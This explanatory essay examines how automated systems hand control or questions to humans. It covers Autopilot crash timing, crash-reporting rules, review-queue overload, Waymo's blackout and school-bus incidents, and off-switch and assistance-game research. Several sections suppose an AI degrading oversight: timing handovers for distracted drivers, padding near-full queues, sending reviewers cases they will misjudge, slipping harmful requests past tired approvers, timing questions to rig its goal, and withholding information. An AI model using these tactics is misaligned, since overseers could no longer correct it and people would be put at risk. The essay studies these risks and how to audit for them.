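Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to supervise it constantly. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles and similar hazards. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*, reported the agency's findings on the first 16 crashes, which injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot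 gave up control less than one second before impact.

A car travels 31 metres in one second at 70 mph, and 36 metres at 130 km/h. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 61 metres to stop. If a driver started braking that hard at the moment of the handover, with a stationary truck 31 metres ahead, the car would still hit the truck at about 49 mph.

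An attentive driver would have had more time than this, since the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video. In most of the 16 crashes the car sounded a collision alert just before impact, and in about half automatic emergency braking at least slowed it down. In many cases drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. Like Bainbridge's written readings, the check for hands on the wheel could be satisfied without paying attention.

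The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes caused 14 deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates, for 109 crashes, how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard beforehand. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 with at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either didn't brake or did so less than a second before the crash.

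Another group of crashes began with a handover that the driver may not have noticed. In 55 cases, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control maintained the car's speed. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Other companies' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched off its own, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

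NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver's attention with few limits on where people could use it. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023, saying that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient in certain circumstances. These figures cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers took over in time. Gaps in Tesla's records also left the overall crash rate uncertain.

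The same kind of crash has continued elsewhere. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot and its developer, comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### Did the late handover shift the blame?

Some of Tesla's critics alleged, based on the one-second figure, that Autopilot switched itself off when it detected an unavoidable crash so that Tesla could truthfully say the system was off at impact.

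The average shows when Autopilot stopped but not why, and the driver may have ended it. In Wang and Zhou's data, the driver had begun to brake or steer before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action, typically by only 0.08 seconds. A log that shows the system switching off just before a crash may therefore record a driver who noticed the danger late and braked. NHTSA's later figures fit this explanation for some crashes but can't confirm it, because the 82% combines drivers who braked very late with drivers who never braked. Emergency braking or a sudden loss of the lane markings could also have ended the automatic steering.

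Tesla would also benefit less than it seems. Its safety reports count a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so switching it off one second before wouldn't remove the crash from Tesla's figures. NHTSA pointed out in 2022 that every state's law holds the human driver responsible, whether or not the assistance is on. A company might still gain in public opinion, or with a jury that didn't understand the timing.

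Investigators would need evidence of intent, such as an engineer's instruction or code that, for no safety purpose, switched the system off when it predicted a crash. NHTSA's closing analysis alleges neither. It blames drivers' inattention and a design that failed to keep them attentive. This doesn't rule out intent on Tesla's part, but ordinary explanations fit the published timing at least as well.

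### Counting the last thirty seconds

A regulator can make the timing of a handover matter less without settling whether that timing was deliberate. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It keeps this window and also covers failed attempts to switch the system on within it. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years with the same window.

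To keep a crash out of the reports, a system would have to hand over control at least 30 seconds before it, which at 70 mph is about 940 metres. The slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed less time than that to take over. A manufacturer that handed over earlier to improve its numbers would therefore have to give drivers a reasonable chance of avoiding the crash.

The rule determines which crashes companies must report, not who is at fault, so it includes crashes where a driver had switched the system off 25 seconds earlier for a good reason. Companies can also report only the crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warns that some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost at once while others rely on customers' complaints, and that the totals are not adjusted for miles driven. Even Tesla largely received data only from crashes that set off airbags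 or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that police record.

The 2025 version loosened the reporting rules somewhat. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. In 2022, a crash involving a Level 2 car was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed away. That alone is no longer enough, but companies must still report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

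### A car that has to keep driving

Many countries in Europe and Asia, though not the United States, apply United Nations rules that deal with the handover itself. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It first allowed them at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it has to make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If there is still no response, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though a severe fault can make it start sooner. It slows the car to a stop with the hazard lights on, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake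 or swerve by itself, whether or not it has already alerted the driver.

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at the usual limit, so it would need to issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead. No sensor can guarantee that much notice of a load falling off a truck, which is why the rules also require the emergency manoeuvre.

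The ten seconds are within the 5-to-15-second range that Liang and colleagues found in the literature, but some drivers need longer, such as the one who took 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157, that driver's car would slow down instead of continuing with nobody in control. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the manoeuvre is only the least bad option.

The regulation also requires a recorder that logs each transition demand, emergency manoeuvre and switch-off, with its cause. If there had been public records like this for Autopilot's crashes, people could have checked whether the driver ended the automation by pressing a pedal or the software ended it.

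A newer regulation, number 171, has covered Level 2 systems since 2024. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly strong warnings, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. UN working groups have drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general. The draft relies more on a manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe than on fixed figures like the ten seconds.

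### Choosing the moment

Ordinary handovers tend to come at bad moments because automation reaches its limits where driving is hard. A system that chose when to hand over could also pick a moment when the driver was occupied, for example with a handheld device. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was 2.54 seconds in conditions without a handheld device and 3.61 seconds with one. Suppose a car at 70 mph hands over five seconds before it would reach a stationary truck, and the driver responds by braking hard. A driver who takes 2.54 seconds to respond stops about 16 metres short of the truck, while one who takes 3.61 seconds hits it at about 38 mph.

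If drivers held a phone 10% of the time and the car ignored this when timing handovers, about one handover in ten would happen while the driver was holding a phone. A system that handed over only when the driver was holding a phone could raise that to every handover, a tenfold increase, and the log would still show the same five seconds of warning.

To hand over control at a bad moment on purpose, a system would have to know what the driver was doing. Cars increasingly monitor their drivers, for good reasons. Liang and colleagues want automation to predict each driver's takeover time and give slower drivers more notice. A system with harmful aims could use the same prediction to choose the moment when the driver was least able to respond. Nobody has found a car doing this. A system that was still steering could cause a crash in simpler ways, so the main reason to use a handover would be to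 make the crash look like the driver's failure.

An investigator examining one such crash would probably find a distracted driver and a system at its limit, as in many of the Autopilot cases. To tell whether the system chose the moment, they would need records of many handovers, including the harmless ones, to check whether drivers were distracted more often during handovers than on similar stretches of road where the car kept control. The US crash reports can't be used for that comparison because they leave out every handover that ended safely.

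## How help requests overload or mislead the people who answer them

Moderators, maintenance planners and remote assistants answer requests from many systems, whereas a driver who takes over from automation deals with one car. A single request can therefore do harm just by making the others wait. The people who answer can also lose concentration or misread what they see, and a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

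### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Suppose a reviewer can clear 60 requests an hour, one at a time, in order of arrival. If 45 requests arrive in an average hour, the reviewer is idle a quarter of the time, yet the average request waits 3 minutes before the reviewer gets to it. At 57 requests an hour, the average wait is 19 minutes.

These waits come from chance. Requests sometimes arrive in clumps, some take longer than others, and the reviewer can't save up idle minutes for later. If λ requests arrive per hour at random, and the reviewer can clear μ per hour with review times that also vary at random (following an exponential distribution), then

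average wait in hours = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)).

If people can answer μ = 60 requests an hour and λ = 45 arrive, the average wait in the queue is 45 / (60 × 15), or 0.05 hours. If λ rises to 57, the wait is 57 / (60 × 3), or about 0.32 hours. Requests rise by only 27%, but the spare capacity, μ − λ, falls from 15 to 3 requests an hour. If more than 60 requests an hour keep arriving, the queue grows without limit.

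One more request therefore adds far more waiting time to a busy queue than to a quiet one. Going from 45 to 46 requests an hour adds 16 minutes to the combined waiting time of that hour's requests, while going from 57 to 58 adds almost ten hours.

A large team keeps waits much shorter in normal times. If 70 such reviewers share one queue and are busy 95% of the time, the average wait is about 10 seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. But short waits give little warning of overload. If requests then rose by half, after an hour about 1,800 would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 25 minutes.

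### Deferring when reviewers are scarce

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, which makes no sense if the 58th request does much more harm than the 46th. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) makes the penalty depend on the review queue. It cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when about 15,000 reviewers covered 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million each.

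In their model, the system can identify a post's type but not how harmful that particular post is. It immediately decides whether to keep the post up and whether to queue it for human review. Its first decision stands until a reviewer gets to the post, so a long queue keeps harmful posts up and harmless ones down for longer.

The system estimates how much loss its decision would cause over the post's lifetime if nobody reviewed it, and multiplies this by a weight. It sends the post for review only if the weighted loss is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A post with a weighted loss of 6 would join the queue behind five others but not behind seven. When a reviewer is free, the system picks a post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

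Platforms often send a post to review if its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng find that this can miss types of post that are harmless on average but include some very harmful ones. A reviewer may be more useful there than on a type that is always mildly borderline. They also find that fixed thresholds send too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free.

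The benchmark for each rule allows for limited review capacity. If posts matter for up to ℓ time steps, the average shortfall against this benchmark grows at least in proportion to ℓ when the system decides everything alone or leaves everything to people. Under the proposed rule, it grows only with the square root of ℓ, so making posts matter 100 times longer multiplies the bound on the shortfall by 10. No deterministic rule can improve on this square-root growth.

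In the model, reviewers always see a post's true harm, however long the queue is. Overload therefore causes delays but no mistakes, though real reviewers would probably do worse.

A rule that responds to the number of posts waiting for review also lets someone prevent reviews. By filling the queue with posts of one type, they could make the system decide later posts of that type without a reviewer. This would also draw reviewers away from other types, because the system sends them first to the type with the most posts waiting.

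### The San Francisco blackout

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights that evening. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

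Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since a car stuck in ordinary congestion could also count. (Reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars probably confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

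The cars could usually manage without help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages.

The delays affected other people too. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests, so the cars' questions also made it harder for people to reach the company.

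Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble.

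Waymo's timeline partly supports him. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged, and it had already begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power. But a company that watched only its response times might have seen little wrong before 5 pm, just as a team of 70 reviewers looks fine until requests exceed its capacity.

The way a company sorts its help requests can make a staff shortage worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor sorting could cause delays to spiral beyond what a lack of staff would explain. He points out that some stalled Waymos were blocking others, so a human assistant might have to free one particular car before another could move. A stalled car might also give the cars behind it a new reason to ask for help, so delays would lead to more requests.

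This is an everyday version of Paul Christiano's worry that many well-behaved systems might all stop and ask for help at once. Each request was cautious on its own, but together they could overwhelm the people answering them without any car being badly designed or malicious.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but they wouldn't give numbers.

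Marking an area may well be the right fix, given how many dark signals the cars crossed. But people then check fewer crossings on the nights when traffic is least normal. An outsider or a faulty system could also misuse this new setting, because marking an area by mistake would reduce requests there without causing an obvious backlog.

### The number nobody would give

All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their cars ask for help, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

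Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's 70 or so assistants are enough. If each request took a minute, 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour. The 829 cars in the blackout area could have used up nearly all of that if each had asked once every 12 minutes, leaving almost nobody for other cities. If each request took ten seconds, the same team could handle six times as many.

Most of the companies did give figures for latency, which is how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant.

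| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters if someone is steering it remotely. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but gave no latency figures. When a car has stopped to ask a question, latency will usually matter much less than the time the request spends in the queue and the time the remote assistant needs to look at the scene.

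### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt reply can also cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires.

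The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied.

The car had stopped safely before it asked for help, and continuing to wait would have caused a delay at worst. Because it asked, a one-word answer from one person was enough to make it pass illegally.

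The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether latency had made the information outdated. Neither seems likely to explain the answer. Waymo accepts foreign licences from its staff abroad, but this assistant was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a split-second delay shouldn't have changed the answer. The assistant may have misread the image or been influenced by the traffic passing the bus, but this is a guess.

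All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi wouldn't follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office says the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

The assurance is weakest when a car asks for help because it is unsure, which is when the companies most need it. A car that asks about a bus's signals has little basis for rejecting the answer. It could still refuse to drive into a child it had detected, because it would have separate evidence of the danger. Rejecting bad advice may therefore prevent many collisions but still let a car break a rule that exists to keep children safe.

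Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses by updating all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company blamed earlier incidents on software that made a car move again when the software classified the car as blocking the bus. The Austin car went wrong because a person gave it a wrong answer, which that update would not have prevented.

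The incidents continued. Talk1370 (2026) reported that the NTSB had added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. NHTSA hasn't yet determined the causes, so it isn't clear how many of these cases involved a remote assistant. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

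### What reviewers should know about a deferred case

A reviewer's accuracy depends partly on what the system tells them. In the wildlife-camera experiments in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues varied whether people learned that the AI system had deferred the image to them and whether they saw the system's prediction.

People became significantly more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred an image but didn't see its prediction. A likely reason is that the system defers the images on which its predictions are least reliable, so relying on those predictions is more likely to lead to mistakes. Knowing that an image was difficult for the system may also encourage people to look more closely.

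This goes against the natural wish to give reviewers everything. It also means that a system could lower a reviewer's accuracy by sharing its own best guess, which most people would regard as helpful. (Wording a question to favour one answer is a more direct method.)

### Rare problems and routine approvals

Reviewers also tend to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to search for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

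Some of these misses may be accidental responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses went away when people could correct their last response. But in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted in further experiments. People could still tell targets from other objects as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback brought that threshold back down.

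Requests from coding agents have a similar pattern if most of them are harmless. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a command or change a file. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless.

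Many of the prompts may not have needed a person. In 2025, Anthropic said that running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, had cut prompts in its internal use by 84%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This may be better supervision for slow mistakes that a person can undo, but it comes too late for a command that deletes something at once.

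### What an ill-meaning system could exploit

A sudden flood of requests, like the forced escalations that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, would do a lot of damage but be easy to notice, and Waymo's new alert is meant to detect such floods. A system trying to slow its overseers down unnoticed would do better to add a few requests to a queue that was already nearly full. An increase from 57 to 58 requests an hour, less than 2%, lengthens the average wait from 19 minutes to 29.

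To do this, the system would need to know how busy the reviewers were. Congestion-aware rules such as Lykouris and Weng's supply that information for a legitimate reason. Extra requests would be even harder to spot during a real emergency, such as a blackout, because they would look like everyone else's. An operator who tracked waiting times would notice the delay sooner than one who counted requests, but would still have to work out which requests were unnecessary.

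A system that had learned to defer could also do harm with very few requests, by using its estimates of human accuracy to send people the cases they are likely to get wrong. The log would then show that a person made each of those decisions. In Austin, cameras on the bus recorded what happened, but most deferred cases have no independent record.

To check whether a system was doing this, an auditor could also give reviewers similar cases chosen at random and compare their error rates. A much higher error rate on the cases the system chose might only mean that it was deferring the hard ones, as it should. The auditor would therefore have to match cases by difficulty, and couldn't rely on the system's own confidence scores to do that.

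Wearing down a reviewer's attention would probably leave the most ordinary-looking record. If the figures from the 2005 search experiment applied here, a system that hid one harmful request among 99 harmless ones would have a 30% chance of getting it past the reviewer. If half of its requests were harmful, each harmful one would have a 7% chance. The real rates could be quite different, because reading a request is a different task from searching an image.

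Even at 30%, the plan would usually fail, and it would expose the harmful request to a person and leave it in the log. A system that could act without permission would have little reason to take that risk. The danger is greater where software blocks the action until someone approves it, because then the system can act only by getting a tired reviewer to approve.

An operator can measure this weakness by planting harmful requests among the real ones, with the harmful actions disabled, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This count would distinguish a team that read every request from one that read none, even though their overall approval rates would be nearly the same. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that frequent planted requests with immediate feedback might also keep reviewers more alert, though each one takes time that reviewers may not have.

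## Questions that steer the answer

Even an alert reviewer answers only the question the system asks, and often sees only what the system shows. A system that learns from people's answers can influence what it learns by choosing what to ask, when to ask it and what to show the person first. Most research on this uses small games between one human and one AI system, in which researchers can calculate the best behaviour. The AI has its own aims in some of these games, but in others it shares the human's aims and still stays silent or hides things.

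### Why an assistant would accept an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic case, in which a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. She knows whether the action is good for her, but the robot doesn't.

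Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

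The proof depends on the human being rational. If she gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by bypassing her once e exceeds 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should bypass her once e exceeds 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Mistakes by tired or rushed reviewers can therefore give even a well-meaning system a reason to stop asking them.

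### When both sides know something

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, but the human is still rational and still shares the robot's goal.

In their main example, an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

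| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human must decide from her version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The pair earns an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 over the four cases.

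They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then earns 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. When the human gets a request, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75, and no other plan does as well. A perfectly helpful AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. In one case out of four, it runs code that she would have refused if she had known what it knew.

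Telling the human more can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks about every piece of code when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, the pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which the AI asks less when it knows less.

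Letting the AI add a message to its request can have the same effect. In one family of games, the AI can face two rare, risky situations or a common, milder one. Without messages, it always asks. With two possible messages, the best plan can be to reserve one for each risky situation and act alone in the common one, so that it hardly ever asks. With three messages, it can tell the human exactly what it has seen and goes back to always asking. (In the example as printed, always asking does equally well with two messages, but a slightly higher payoff for one outcome breaks the tie.)

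If the AI can pass on everything it knows, always asking is among the best plans. In the file example, an AI that could say "legacy" or "modern" could ask every time, and the pair would earn 2. Problems arise when the AI can pass on only part of what it knows, as is usually the case with a short approval prompt.

These proofs show that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble them. They also assume that asking a question doesn't itself reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round. Within the model, the AI's silence is good for the human because it maximises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case the same silence could harm her.

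### A warning the human would ignore

An AI may also keep quiet because it expects the human to ignore its request. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that chooses whether to act or ask while a human chooses whether to trust it or step in. They prove that if the agent gains from acting alone more often, doing so can't make the human worse off, provided that a single shared function captures both sides' incentives and asking is a burden in a sense they define. They present these conditions as requirements for designers to build in. In their model, neither side has private information.

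*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound, but −840 if a bracket is failing, because the stack will probably topple. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is failing. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49.

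She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%. Asking would lose time valued at 100, so the robot, which has the same objective as she does, doesn't ask, and the stack topples.

The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she can then infer from the request that she should stop the action. The operator in the example is not fully rational, since she ignores what a request implies. Tong shows that she could learn this over time, either from toppled stacks or because the robot keeps asking until she takes its requests seriously.

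Frequent, trivial requests would presumably make this problem worse. If people approve nearly everything a coding agent proposes, the agent has less to gain by asking about the one change it has doubts about. If it stays silent, its log would look much like that of an agent that found the same fault and intended the damage.

### Hiding things from the person who answers

An assistant can also influence an answer by controlling what the person sees beforehand. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find three reasons why an assistant that shares a person's goals might still show them less, even when it could show more without giving up anything else.

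One reason an assistant might misrepresent a person's options is to learn her preferences. In the paper's example, a woman chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the processor's brand. The assistant doesn't know her preferences and will later have to choose machines for her. This time both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine so that her choice reveals which type of processor she prefers. She doesn't know that it is testing her preferences.

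Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions, because she can state her preferences. Messages that go only from the assistant to her don't help, since she has the missing information. The incentive also disappears if she plays optimally, but that could require a strange code in which she might have to pick the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics processors", whatever she thought of its brand. Stating preferences also takes time, so an assistant with many decisions to make might avoid asking directly.

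Another reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on what it knows. Suppose someone wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. If it can't tell her, it can hide the versions that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this purpose if it can send her unlimited messages that she understands, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't.

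The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. In a standard model of human error, people make more mistakes when they think less is at stake. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4, so they choose it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93.

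Neither side has private information in this example, so the human's mistakes alone are enough to break the guarantee that the assistant needn't hide anything. The gain is small, and the study tested its ideas in simulations, not on people. Still, finding that an assistant hid information wouldn't be enough for an auditor to conclude that it was hostile. The cluster user might reasonably object to a faked choice even if it served her well later.

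### When the answer sets the goal

In the games described so far, the human's preferences are fixed before the AI does anything, and her answers are evidence about them. Some learning systems instead adopt whatever goal the answer specifies, which gives them a stronger incentive to manipulate the question.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent's own behaviour can change which goal it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so answers can reveal the goal but not alter it. Their example is a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor",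 the child can determine which career it adopts by deciding which parent to ask.

An agent could do the same by choosing when to ask. Suppose a programming agent must ask whether its manager wants a quick patch or a full rewrite. It gets a reward of 10 for a patch if she asks for one, and 1 for a rewrite if she asks for that, because a rewrite is harder to do well. At 9 am she asks for a patch 20% of the time. At 5 pm, when she wants to go home, she asks for one 90% of the time. Waiting until 5 pm lowers the agent's reward by 2, whichever she asks for.

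If the agent asks at 9 am, its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. If it asks at 5 pm, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 2 = 7.1. It therefore waits until 5 pm, even though the delay makes either job worth 2 less. The log shows that the agent asked its manager and did what she said. An agent can do this without a hostile aim if its reward depends on her answer and it has some knowledge of her habits. The mentor in Plaut's proofs answers the same way at any time, so an agent there couldn't gain by choosing when to ask.

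Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what a person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour. Here the goal could be whatever the manager would have said at 9 am. Waiting until 5 pm would then carry a penalty of 2 and couldn't change the goal, so the agent would ask in the morning.

Preventing the agent from shifting the odds isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to want either colour to win, but it makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

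Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on the career example, with parents, money and a stethoscope on a small grid. When the mother would certainly say "banker", the agent still went to ask her, because only an actual answer could settle its goal. The detour cut its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent never asked. Without an answer, it gave equal weight to the two careers, so it went straight for the money and expected a reward of 4.9. It earned −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it.

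These results don't require a rational human, because the human is only a source of answers. But the remedy, an uninfluenceable learning process, has the serious drawback of leaving people less room to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking.

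### Advisers with aims of their own

A misaligned AI might use its questions and reports to steer a human toward a decision that the AI prefers and the human doesn't. Economists have studied human advisers with conflicting preferences like these since Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models an informed adviser who sends a message to someone who then decides. The message affects the two of them only through that decision.

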